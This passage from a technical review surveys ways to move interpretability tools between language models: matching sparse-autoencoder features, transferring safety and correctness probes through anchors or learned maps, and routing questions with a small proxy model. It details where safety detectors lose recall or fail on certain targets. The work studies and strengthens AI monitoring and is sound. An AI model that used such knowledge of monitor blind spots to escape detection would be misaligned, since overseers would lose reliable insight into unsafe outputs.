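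For English to German, 85% of 870 such trials succeeded. The ceiling was 98%, measured by giving the German model its own activations for the other country, which need no rotation. Random activations with matching statistics succeeded about half the time. Across five target languages, rotated English activations succeeded in 66% to 85% of trials, and the ceiling ranged from 76% to 98%. English activations inserted without rotation did worse than chance.

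This measure is lenient because the probability of "Paris" only has to rise, so the 85% is not the share of trials in which the German model would have answered "Paris". Zhou and colleagues also chose the starting layer that gave the best results for each language. Still, the same rotation beat random activations on six more kinds of fact between English and German, though three of those samples were small. This is good evidence that separately trained models can encode the same facts in compatible ways, as Huh and colleagues' Platonic hypothesis would predict. It also gives some hope for proxies of closed models, whose training data outsiders do not know. But the models in the fact experiment were all the same size, so the experiment does not test the effect of scale.

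### What a match rate can and cannot show

Even two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features each on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random seed. The autoencoders shared about 30% of their features. So a similar match rate between a small and a large model would not show that the models differ.

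One way around this is to train a single dictionary on several models at once. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did, and its features correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as features matched between separate dictionaries after training. This suggests that matching finished dictionaries misses much of what models share. But some of the agreement comes from the training, which rewards features that can reconstruct every model's activations.

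A feature that two models share may also fire on different inputs in each. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained a single autoencoder in a space shared by several models and compared each model's list of the inputs that activated a feature most. Across 590 features, the median overlap (inputs on both lists divided by inputs on either) was 0.569, which means two lists of 100 inputs would have about 73 in common. A threshold tuned on one model could therefore catch different cases on another.

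Methods that look for common features can also miss features that only one model has. A crosscoder is an autoencoder that reconstructs two models' activations from a single set of features, and a feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces its error more than a feature that helps with only one. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) tested crosscoders on artificial data with known features and found that they consistently learned exclusive features later than shared ones. They therefore reserved some of the crosscoder's features for each model, which recovered more of the exclusive features but usually produced more false positives.

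When applied to real models, the method found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. It did not find this feature in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Turning the feature up or down changed whether GPT-OSS-20B reproduced such text. The smaller model might still recognise a request for copyrighted text, but its features would be a poor guide to whether GPT-OSS-20B will refuse. The two models differ in training as well as size, so size may not explain the difference in features.

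Overcounting shared features is harder to establish than undercounting them. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) argue that a standard crosscoder overestimates what two models share, because many of its "shared" features pointed in nearly unrelated directions in their two small models. But separately trained models have arbitrary axes, so even a truly shared feature could point in unrelated directions.

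### Features that split, and detectors that rely on one

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* tests the effect of size more directly. It trained probes for more than 100 properties of text on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, restricting each probe to a few neurons. Results for parts of speech and compound words looked much the same at every size, but single neurons for some facts about people appeared only in larger models. A small model may still encode such a fact across many neurons, so the lack of a single neuron for it does not prove that the feature is absent.

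Other features seem to divide as models grow. The study suggests that a small model might have one neuron for words in all capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouted words. The larger model also depends less on any one neuron. Switching off a single French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the largest.

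Autoencoder features split too, but a larger dictionary can cause this even when the model stays the same. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate features for its digits, letters and ASCII content in a larger dictionary for the same model. The paper argues that splitting partly reflects assumptions built into the autoencoder. Comparing a small model's small dictionary with a large model's large one therefore mixes the effects of model size and dictionary size.

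A related problem is absorption, where a feature stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature for female names that stops firing on "Lily" once the dictionary has a separate feature for that name. The feature then represents "all female names except Lily", although its label and strongest examples may look unchanged.

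Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured how large such holes can get in models that turn text into vectors for tasks such as search. In a dictionary of 512 features, the feature for words starting with "a" fired on 96.2% of the words starting with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048 features for the same model, the corresponding feature fired on only 23.6% of them, while a new "ab" feature fired on 87.3%. A detector relying only on the "a" feature would miss about three quarters of the "ab" words with the larger dictionary.

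However, splitting may not be permanent. The general "a" feature recovered in still larger dictionaries, and the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use more features at a time. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. The features that persisted tended to be common. This may explain why Paulo and Belrose found so little agreement between two very large dictionaries, which contain many rare features.

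In proxy reading, a detector's accuracy depends on whether the small model's feature covers every kind of case, not on how the large model's features split. A "weapons" feature that doesn't fire on nerve agents would miss them for every target model. Small dictionaries can also merge unrelated topics into one feature, which can cause false alarms. In one of Peng and colleagues' 4,096-feature dictionaries, for example, the same feature fires on mathematical transforms and on questions about the Transformers films.

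Moving a feature to the large model adds the risk that its best match there is only one of several narrower features. The two may correlate well because they agree on the most common kind of case, even if the match misses rarer kinds. Combining several related features, or training a probe on the whole activation, makes a detector less dependent on any single feature. Either way, the developer should measure recall separately for each kind of harmful request, including the rare ones.

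## Can a probe built on a small model be used on a large one?

Copying a probe's weights from one model to another fails even when the two models have the same shape. Bakker and Louizos tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation. They trained linear probes on one model's activations for multiple-choice trivia questions, then ran them unchanged on the other model. The average AUROC was 48.0%, which is about chance, compared with 96.6% for probes used on the model they were trained on. Individual results ranged from 19.6% to 69.5%. A probe at 19.6% would be useful with its predictions reversed, but finding that out requires labels from the second model, which copying the probe was meant to make unnecessary.

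The second model's activations did contain the information. When Bakker and Louizos described each input by its position relative to a shared set of examples, the average for the same two models rose to 94.0%. Other groups learn a map from one model's activations to another's.

### Describing an input by its angles to shared examples

The shared examples are the anchors mentioned in the first section, and the approach builds on relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023. The angle between a new input's activation u and an anchor's activation v is

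angle(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (|u| |v|))

where |u| is the length of u. The probe trains on one model's angles, and its frozen weights then score the other model's.

Rotating all of a model's activations, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the angles between them, so the arbitrary choice of axes doesn't matter. Stretching some directions more than others does change the angles, so the method depends on the two models arranging inputs in roughly the same way.

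Suppose there are two anchors, and the small model has two numbers per activation while the large one has three. The values are invented.

| Prompt | Small model | Angles to A and B | Large model | Angles to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor A: How do I break into a house? | (1, 0) | | (0, 0, 2) | |
| Anchor B: How do I bake bread? | (0, 1) | | (0, 3, 0) | |
| How do I get into my neighbour's wifi? | (1.73, 1) | 30°, 60° | (1, 1, 2) | 35°, 66° |
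| How do I ice a cake? | (1, 1.73) | 60°, 30° | (1, 3, 1) | 72°, 25° |

A probe trained on the small model might learn to subtract the angle to A from the angle to B and flag anything above zero. On the small model, the wifi prompt scores 30 and the cake prompt −30. On the large model, the same rule gives 31 and −47, so it still flags only the wifi prompt.

Bakker and Louizos drew the anchors at random from the training data, and the probe learned a weight for each anchor. They used 300 anchors for trivia and maths and 600 for safety. On most of the trivia tests, the results barely changed between 100 and 400 anchors.

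Bakker and Louizos avoid having to choose which layer to read in each model by joining the activations from all layers into one vector before computing the angles. For Llama-3.1-8B, that vector has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries, but the probe still receives only one angle per anchor. They don't rescale the layers first, so the layers with the largest activations have the most influence on the angles.

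Replacing activations with a few hundred angles reduces probe performance very little within a single model. Anchored probes came within 1.4 points of ordinary probes on every trivia dataset. They were 1.1 and 1.6 points worse on the two safety datasets and 3.9 points better on maths.

### How well anchored probes transfer

Bakker and Louizos ran their main tests on six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for trivia and safety, and on four models with 4 to 12 billion for maths. They used each model in turn as the target. They chose which of the other models' probes to transfer by testing each one on the remaining source models and keeping the one with the best average, without using any labels from the target.

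The trivia questions have two or four options, and the probes read the final prompt token. Some predict which option the target will choose, and others predict which is correct. For the safety probe, the target replied to prompts from two public collections, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and the guard model Llama Guard 3 labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The probe predicts that label from activations across the whole reply. The maths probe reads the first 128 tokens of the target's solution and predicts whether the final answer will be correct.

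| What the probe predicts | AUROC, trained on the target | AUROC, transferred | Above-chance AUROC kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option the target will choose | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.1% |
| Correct option | 93.7% | 89.6% | 90.7% |
| Whether the target's reply is unsafe | 91.2% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Whether the target's solution will be correct | 81.8% | 78.0% | 88.1% |

The last column subtracts 50 points from both AUROCs before dividing, so a transferred probe that only guessed would score 0%.

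The near-perfect result for the target's choice is the least surprising, because the probe reads the activation immediately before the target writes a single letter, when the choice is mostly settled. The result still shows that different models encode being about to write "B" in similar ways.

The correct option depends only on the question, so the label is the same for every target. But a good model usually chooses the correct option, so a probe can score well by detecting the model's choice. The six models answered 95.8% of the two-option SciQ questions and 87.4% of the MMLU ones correctly, and transfer barely reduced performance on either dataset. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, they answered only 68.8% correctly, and AUROC fell from 89.1% to 73.1% with transfer. This suggests that the transferred probes mostly detect the target's choice, while a probe trained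 on the target also detects other signs of the truth.

The maths result is better evidence about how the target responds, because the labels come from grading each target's own solutions. The transferred probe scored 78.0%, about the same as the 77.9% for an ordinary probe trained on the target's labels. Both probes may succeed partly by detecting hard problems, which any model would be less likely to solve.

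Transfer also worked fairly well when both the model and the data changed. A probe trained on one model's solutions to competition problems scored 70.5% on another model's solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. An ordinary probe moved between the same datasets within a single model scored only 63.0%. Transfer was less reliable for safety. A probe trained on BeaverTails scored 65.1% when tested on a new model with Toxic-chat, while transfer in the opposite direction scored 79.6%. Toxic-chat contains real conversations, which tended to lie further from the anchors.

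### From 1 billion to 70 billion parameters

None of those tests involves a large gap in size. Bakker and Louizos tested one using three Llama 3 models and two-option MMLU questions from all subjects. The probe's task was again to predict the correct option. The table gives AUROC.

| Probe trained on | Used on 1B | Used on 8B | Used on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 68.2% | 86.5% | 94.8% |
| 8B | 51.2% | 87.3% | 95.3% |
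| 70B | 50.5% | 76.0% | 96.0% |

A probe trained on the 1-billion-parameter model and moved to the 70-billion-parameter one scored within 1.2 points of a probe trained directly on the large model. So a developer could build the probe on a model that takes far less compute to run. More training data improved transfer only slightly in this experiment, from an average of 75.8% across pairs with 1,000 questions to 76.5% with 10,000.

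The same probe scored much lower, 68.2%, on the 1B model it was built on. It therefore succeeds on the large model because of what that model's activations contain, and the small model supplied only the weights for reading them. The correct option is the same whichever model processes the question, so proxy reading with the 1B model would also score 68.2% here. A probe can thus transfer almost perfectly from a small model even when that model's own activations would be a poor substitute for the large model's.

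Probes built on either of the larger models performed near chance on the 1B model. Bakker and Louizos suggest that these probes may rely on distinctions that the small model lacks or encodes differently. This result matters less to anyone moving probes from small models to large ones. The evidence for that direction is encouraging, but it covers one model family and one kind of question.

### Where anchored probes fail

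Probes from other models also work poorly on weak targets outside the size experiment. On two-option TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B answered only 55.8% of the questions correctly, and probes from the other five models averaged 46.4% on it. A probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B's own activations still worked well. Across 36 combinations of target and trivia dataset, the target's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.976 with how well other models' probes worked on it.

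Probes can also fail on large targets, so weakness in the target model isn't the only cause. The maths probes failed on GPT-OSS-20B, which is larger than any of the models they came from. They reached 52.4%, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own labels reached 78.7%, so the activations contained information that the transferred probes missed. Probes for the correct trivia option averaged 94.4% on the same model, so its activations aren't generally incompatible with those of the other models. GPT-OSS-20B is the only mixture-of-experts model in the maths test, in which each token passes through only some of the model's sub-networks. Bakker and Louizos mention this as a possible cause but can't separate it from other differences in design and training.

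Safety probes also transferred poorly to some newer families. On Toxic-chat, the transferred probe scored 87.6% on OLMo-3-7B, close to the 89.6% of that model's own probe. It scored 72.6% on Gemma-3-12B, whose own probe scored 86.9%, and 66.9% on GPT-OSS-20B, whose own probe scored 73.1%. GPT-OSS-20B's score is low partly because its signal is hard to read even with its own labels. On BeaverTails, the transferred probe scored even lower on Gemma (63.0%) and GPT-OSS-20B (57.5%), but these scores are very noisy because only 1.0% to 4.8% of the three models' replies were unsafe, or roughly 2 to 10 in a test set of 200.

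AUROC understates how much detection a probe loses in use when it is transferred. At a 10% false-positive rate, a safety probe trained on the target caught 82.0% of unsafe replies on BeaverTails, and a transferred one caught 63.5%. Recall fell from 65.9% to 53.0% on Toxic-chat, and from 49.1% to 38.7% on maths, where recall means the share of correct solutions identified. About a tenth of the Toxic-chat replies were unsafe, so among 1,000 replies the transferred probe would catch about 53 of 100 unsafe ones and raise 90 false alarms. These figures assume a threshold that gives exactly a 10% false-positive rate on the target, which an operator can't set without at least some replies known to be harmless.

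Bakker and Louizos tested whether similarity between two models' anchor distances predicts how well safety probes transfer between them. The rank correlation between this similarity and the share of AUROC kept was 0.22 on BeaverTails and about zero on Toxic-chat. CKA didn't reliably predict transfer either. One reason may be that transfer depends on direction, whereas these similarity scores are the same both ways. On BeaverTails, a probe moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B scored 82.9%, and one moved from Mistral to Llama scored 42.9%. Matching the models by size made no difference on average, and choosing both from the same family added about 4 points.

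The models share a good deal of structure, even though a single similarity score doesn't predict transfer. In another experiment, Bakker and Louizos hid the pairing of 600 anchors between two models and tried to recover it using only the distances among the anchors. They recovered 20.7% of the pairs, compared with 0.16% for random matching. Safety probes averaged 79.0% with this partly wrong matching, 83.2% with the correct matching, and 54.8% with the anchors shuffled. Recovery was much higher within a model family (46.8% on Toxic-chat) than across families (5.3%).

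### When the target itself changes

Anchors can also help a probe keep working after its own model is updated. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on two Qwen2.5 models to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound alarming. They then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples, half of which taught them to refuse unsafe requests. Ordinary probes lost 8 to 10 points of AUROC on the 3-billion-parameter model and 5 to 8 on the 7-billion one. Anchored probes that combined six layers lost 3 to 4 points on the smaller model and about 1 point or less on the larger one.

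Anchors alone do not explain the improvement. On the 7-billion-parameter model, anchored probes that used one layer at a time lost 7 to 13 points, more than the ordinary probes did. Combining layers seems to matter a lot here, perhaps because an update that disturbs one layer has less effect on an angle computed over several layers.

### Moving a probe through a learned map

The alternative to anchors is a learned translation, such as the affine maps of Chen and colleagues. With s for the small model's activation and l for the large model's, those maps are

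l ≈ Ms + b

s ≈ Nl + c

where M and N are matrices and b and c are constant vectors. N is not simply the inverse of M, which doesn't exist when the activations differ in length.

A probe's weights and a steering vector look alike, since both are lists with one number for each entry of the activation. They nevertheless have to move between models by different rules. A steering vector δ is a change in the activation. If the small model's activation moves from s to s + δ, its translation moves by

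(M(s + δ) + b) − (Ms + b) = Mδ

The constant cancels, so the steering vector moves by the forward map M.

A probe is a rule for turning an activation into a score, w·s. To apply it to the large model, one has to express s in terms of l, which takes the reverse map:

w·s ≈ w·(Nl + c) = (Nᵀw)·l + w·c

The probe's new weights are therefore Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is the transpose of N (N with its rows and columns swapped). The constant w·c shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect AUROC, but the operator must add it to keep using the old threshold.

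For example, suppose the small model's activation is (p, q) and the large model's is (10p, q). A probe with weights (1, 1) computes p + q on the small model. The reverse map divides the first entry by ten, so the new weights are (0.1, 1) and the score on the large model is 0.1 × 10p + q, which is again p + q. Moving the weights by the forward map would give (10, 1) and a score of 100p + q, which barely depends on q. But (10, 1) is correct for a steering vector of (1, 1), because raising p by one raises the large model's first entry by ten. The rules for probes and steering vectors agree only in special cases, such as when the map is a pure rotation.

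Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two rules on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 unlabelled texts made from Wikipedia sentences, using one layer slightly before the middle of each model. They then transferred two kinds of probe between the models, one for whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question is true and one for whether a Yelp review is positive. With six ordered pairs of models, this made twelve transfers.

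Every transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. With the wrong rule, the four transfers into Gemma kept only −10% to 17%, probably because Gemma's activations have large components unrelated to either property, like the stretched entry in the example. A map restricted to rotation did about as well as the affine map in ten of the twelve cases.

The maps explained only 13% to 47% of the variance in the target's activations on the texts used to test the probes. The probes still worked because each needs the map to preserve only one direction. Transferred steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and in eleven of the twelve cases steering kept a smaller share of its effect than the probe kept of its performance. Sadeghi and Becker caution that probe AUROC and steering effect are different quantities and that poor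 maps may explain part of the steering loss.

The 81% to 91% figure also overstates how well the probes transfer, because when AUROC is near 100%, separating the classes further barely raises it. Sadeghi and Becker converted AUROC to the distance between the two classes in standard deviations, assuming normally distributed scores, and found that the transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of that distance. If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 97% and the transferred probe keeps 72% of the distance, the transferred probe's AUROC is still 91%, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate is about 34%, compared with about 63% for the target's own probe.

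Another probe used the last token of a factual question to predict whether the model would fail to answer correctly in six attempts. Transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUROC. However, most failures were replies such as "I don't know", so the probe largely predicts whether the model will decline to answer. The questions that the models couldn't answer also overlapped moderately, and some of the probes' success may come from recognising obscure questions. All three models have 8 to 12 billion parameters, so the study does not test transfer across a large gap in size.

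### Matching layers

An affine map between two layers doesn't specify which layers to pair. Researchers usually pair layers by relative depth, such as layer 8 of 16 with layer 16 of 32. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead learn the pairing as part of the map in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*.

Their method, called MATCHA, translates activations from the model being monitored into the space of the model that the probe was built on. It starts from the final prompt token's activations at every layer. Each layer of the probe's model has a learned vector called a query, and each layer of the monitored model produces a key from its current activation. Comparing the two gives a table of weights:

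weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q and K hold the queries and keys, d is their length, and softmax makes the weights in each row positive and scales them to sum to one. For instance, the method might reconstruct layer 10 of the probe's model from 50% of the monitored model's layer 20, 30% of layer 19 and 20% of layer 21. A projection and a small neural network, shared by all layers, then turn the mixture into an activation that the original probe can take as input.

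With a purely affine map, translating the activation gives the same score as translating the probe's weights, since both compute w·(Nl + c). MATCHA's layer weights change with the input, so it has to translate each new activation, which takes about 0.06 milliseconds.

Sudakov and colleagues trained maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from a collection of about 1,000 conversations. The learned weights roughly followed relative depth, but each layer drew on several neighbouring layers. Keeping only the best layer made the translations worse.

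A better translation did not always help the probe much. When the monitored model had more layers than the probe's model, the translated activation lay closest to the correct prompt's activation 84.7% of the time, versus 75.7% for pairing by relative depth. Yet probes for hallucinations on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, improved only from 65.4% to 65.8%. The gains were larger when the monitored model had fewer layers (66.4% to 69.3%) or equally many (64.6% to 68.3%). Sudakov and colleagues label these groups by size but sort the models by number of layers, so the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B counts as bigger than the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count.

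Bakker and Louizos likewise found little benefit from choosing layers carefully. They used labelled data from the source models to select the best depth for single-layer anchored probes. These probes tied with probes that combined all layers on BeaverTails, at 86.4%, and did slightly worse on Toxic-chat. Precise layer matching therefore seems less important for moving a probe than for reproducing the other model's activations.

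Two earlier systems also learn a new component for each model or pair of models. ACT-ViT (Bar-Shalom et al., 2025) detects hallucinations by passing each language model's activations through its own linear adapter, then through a shared vision transformer, a type of network designed for images. The transformer is trained on labelled activations from several models and datasets, so a new model needs only its own adapter. Oozeer et al. (2025) learned maps between a layer of one model and a layer of another, and used them to transfer steering interventions between models.

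### Fewer labels, but the same access

These methods reduce the need for labels but, like all probe transfer, still require access to the target's activations for every input. Sudakov and colleagues therefore limit their method to open models and to providers who run it on their own closed models. The safety and maths probes of Bakker and Louizos also read tokens the target has already written, so they can't screen a prompt before the target starts replying.

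The setup takes little data and no labels. Bakker and Louizos's method needs one pass over 300 to 600 anchors, and the two studies that learned a map used roughly 1,000 prompts and 12,800 short texts. This spares a developer from labelling about 600 of the target's replies for a safety probe or 2,000 of its solutions for a maths probe.

Checking that the transfer worked uses up some of that saving. The GPT-OSS-20B maths probe dropped to chance, and nothing in the unlabelled data indicated the failure, so a new target needs at least a small labelled test. Fifty correct and fifty incorrect solutions would be enough to detect a failure that severe, because a useless probe's AUROC has a standard error of about 6 points at that sample size. Unsafe replies are much harder to collect. If only 1% of a target's replies are unsafe, finding fifty means checking about 5,000 replies, far more than the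 600 that Bakker and Louizos used to train a probe.

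## Can a small model's activations predict whether a larger model will succeed?

Researchers test whether proxy reading can predict success by giving both models the same questions, grading the target's answers, and checking whether the proxy's signals separate the questions the target got right from those it got wrong. Most of this research comes from people building routers, which choose a model to answer each question.

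### Borrowed confidence

The surrogate method of Shrivastava and colleagues was an early version that used another model's answer probabilities instead of its activations. Llama 2's answer probabilities predicted whether GPT-4 was correct with an AUROC of 65.7%, only slightly better than the 64.6% from GPT-4's own stated confidence. The same probabilities reached 73.8% on Llama 2's own answers, so their margin above chance was about two thirds as large for GPT-4 as for Llama 2.

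The surrogate helped more when combined with GPT-4's own estimate. GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 on half of the questions and used only eight different values, which left many questions tied. Llama 2's probabilities were nearly all different, so adding 0.1% of Llama 2's probability to GPT-4's stated confidence does little more than break those ties, yet it raised the AUROC to 69.2%.

Shrivastava and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was a better surrogate for GPT-4 than the 13-billion-parameter version. Its right and wrong answers also correlated more closely with GPT-4's (0.39 versus 0.19). A surrogate's confidence seems to predict another model's correctness to the extent that the two models fail on the same questions. But on TruthfulQA, Llama 2's probabilities scored only about 54% for GPT-4's answers, well below the 66.5% for GPT-4's own stated confidence.

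### The prefill router

The router of Varshney and colleagues instead reads activations from a layer in the upper half of an open model, which they call the encoder. To choose the layer for a given target, they calculate

J = |μ₁ − μ₀|² / (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀)

where μ₁ is the average activation over questions that the target answered correctly, μ₀ is the average over those it got wrong, and the denominator adds up the variance within the two groups. J is high when the two averages lie far apart compared with the spread around them. Choosing layers by J gave almost the same AUROC as trying every layer.

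The activation still has thousands of entries, so the router uses principal component analysis to keep only the 50 to 300 directions along which activations vary most. It does this for each target and joins the results into one list. A small neural network then uses the list to predict each target's probability of success. Because all the targets share this network, one model's graded answers also help it predict how the others will do. Varshney and colleagues train ten copies of the network from different random starting points and average the five that do best on validation data.

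To compare encoders, they fitted simpler linear probes to 100 compressed features from each. They used 9,662 questions from ten benchmarks, with answers from eleven strong models. The table gives the AUROC for four of those target models.

| Encoder | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.9% | 79.3% | 73.9% | 75.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-30B | 85.0% | 78.7% | 73.5% | 75.5% |
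| Qwen3.5-35B | 90.1% | 83.7% | 78.6% | 81.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.5% | 80.4% | 74.8% | 76.8% |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 89.9% | 82.7% | 77.5% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 90.6% | 84.4% | 79.8% | 82.5% |

Open models can predict the success of closed ones fairly well, although the encoders, at 20 to 122 billion parameters, are not small. The larger encoder in each family did better, but family mattered more than size. Qwen3.5-35B beat gpt-oss-120b by 3 to 5 points on all eleven targets, while using Qwen3.5-122B instead added only 0.8 points on average.

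A second pool of nine targets included the encoders themselves, which allows a comparison between a target's own activations and those of another model.

| Target | AUROC, target's own activations | AUROC, Qwen3.5-35B's activations |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 87.9% |
| Nemotron-Nano-30B | 75.0% | 88.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.4% | 85.6% |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 85.6% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 88.6% | 88.3% |

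For four of these five targets, Qwen3.5-35B's activations predicted success better than the target's own, and for the fifth, its larger sibling, they were nearly as good. Varshney and colleagues point out that the Qwen activations spread over more directions and separate right from wrong answers more cleanly, but this describes the difference more than it explains it. The compression step may also contribute, since the directions with the most variance need not be the ones that matter for success, and some targets may lose more of their signal than others. Either way, the result makes more sense if the probes mostly measure how hard the question is, which some models represent more clearly than others, than if most of the useful signal is specific to the target.

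The full network averaged 85.6% on the eleven strong models, compared with 80.4% for the best router that used a text embedding. But the linear probes on gpt-oss-20b and Nemotron-Nano-30B averaged only 79.8% and 79.0%. The comparison is uneven because the text router used a neural network rather than a linear probe, but it suggests that a poorly chosen encoder could lose most of the advantage over text.

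### A scout with 4 billion parameters

Milios and Pal (2026), in *Scout Before You Route*, used a far smaller proxy, a frozen Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters that they call the scout. They joined the activations from eight of its layers, using both the last token's activation and the average over all tokens. For each target, they fit two linear probes, one to predict whether its answer will be correct and one to predict how many tokens it will write.

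The main target models are gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each at two levels of reasoning effort, and deepseek-v4-flash. These are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the cost of answering a question depends heavily on how much they write. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the 90th-percentile output length was 11 to 121 times the 10th-percentile length, depending on the model.

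The router picks the target with the highest value of

V × (probability of success) − (expected cost)

where V is what a correct answer is worth. Suppose V is $1 per thousand correct answers. A cheap model has a 50% chance of success and costs $0.10 per thousand calls, so it scores 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. A strong model has a 90% chance and usually costs $0.90, so it scores zero and the cheap model gets the question. If the scout predicts that this particular question needs only a short answer, costing the strong model $0.30, the strong model scores 0.60 and gets it instead. (These numbers are invented, but most of the switches in the experiments were of this kind or the reverse.)

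The table compares how well the scout and a text-embedding model of the same size predicted success on each dataset, averaged over the targets. The last two columns show the cost saved at equal accuracy, compared with a router that uses the same success predictions but assumes each model's median output length for every question, as Varshney and colleagues do.

| Dataset | Success AUROC, scout | Success AUROC, text embedding | Saved with predicted length | Saved with true length |
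|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 83% | 75% | 27.8% | 40.1% |
| APPS (code) | 84% | 75% | 16.8% | 34.4% |
| CodeContests (code) | 74% | 65% | 9.4% | 35.8% |
| BigCodeBench (code) | 64% | 61% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Omni-MATH (maths) | 83% | 73% | 31.5% | 51.9% |
| AIME (maths) | 78% | 65% | 14.9% | 29.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 72% | 64% | 23.4% | 58.0% |
| SuperGPQA (knowledge) | 57% | 54% | 33.0% | 60.6% |
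| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 79% | 76% | 23.5% | 38.1% |

The scout saved 9% to 33% on eight of the nine datasets. On the ninth, BigCodeBench, there was little to save because the solutions are all fairly short. These savings show that predicting length is useful, but they are very weak evidence of how well the scout predicts success. The largest was on SuperGPQA, where the success probes were barely better than guessing.

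The success columns are more relevant to whether a small model can predict a larger one's correctness. AUROCs of 72% to 84% on seven datasets are a good result for a 4-billion-parameter model and linear probes. The test is also harder than the prefill router's, because each AUROC comes from a single benchmark, so the probe can't raise it by telling an easy benchmark from a hard one.

The text-embedding model was Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. It predicted success less well than the scout on every dataset, by 3 to 13 points, and was also worse at predicting length. Routers using its length predictions cost more than the scout's on all nine datasets. The difference was statistically clear on LiveCodeBench, Omni-MATH, MMLU-Pro and AIME, where the scout's router was 10% to 23% cheaper. The activations therefore give a linear probe useful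 information beyond what the question is about. Further training of the proxy did not help. On Omni-MATH, a fully fine-tuned 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 saved 20.0%, while the same model, frozen, with a linear probe saved 31.9%, though this comparison used a single split of the training data.

### How small can the proxy be?

Milios and Pal repeated the experiment on three datasets with Qwen3 scouts from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest scout saved 24.1% on LiveCodeBench, 27.9% on Omni-MATH and 17.0% on MMLU-Pro. Scouts with 1.7 billion parameters or more saved 24.9–28.8%, 27.9–30.7% and 19.4–20.7% on the same datasets, respectively, and the savings did not rise steadily with size. Scouts from three other families, with 1.7 to 3.8 billion parameters, saved a few percentage points less than the main scout on Omni-MATH and MMLU-Pro.

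The length savings don't measure how well a scout predicts success, so a larger scout might still do that better. A comparison of whole routers tested this by having each scout predict both success and length, and by including the scout's own computation in the total cost. At the same accuracy, the router with the main 4-billion-parameter scout cost 7.3% less on LiveCodeBench and 10.5% less on MMLU-Pro than the router with the 14-billion-parameter scout.

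The scout's pass over a prompt takes 19 to 28 milliseconds on one high-end GPU. Because the targets here are very cheap, that is enough to use up 2% to 10% of the saving on four datasets and about 30% on two with long prompts. The share would be smaller with more expensive targets.

### New kinds of question

All of these figures come from test questions that resemble the training questions. In a harder test, Varshney and colleagues removed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, from the training data and tested the router on it. The prefill router's average AUROC was 63.7%, against at most 55.4% for the text routers. Its average on the full mixture of benchmarks was 88.2%, but part of the difference arises because a mixture is easier to rank than a single hard exam. A milder shift, from science and maths questions to humanities and social science ones, lowered the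 router's accuracy by only 0.7 points.

Milios and Pal tested their router on seven benchmarks after training it on other benchmarks from the same broad area, using no labels from the seven. On LiveCodeBench, APPS, MMLU-Pro and AIME, it saved about as much as a router trained on the benchmark itself, or more. The saving dropped from 33.0% to 22.5% on SuperGPQA and from 17.8% to 4.0% on Omni-MATH. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the router cost 3.4% more than median pricing.

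Even where the transfer worked, it worked mostly because of the length probe. The AUROC for predicting success on LiveCodeBench fell from 83% to 67%. A router that combined the transferred success probes with median lengths cost 9.4% more than one that also used median lengths but was trained on LiveCodeBench. Length predictions thus seem to transfer to new tasks better than success predictions.

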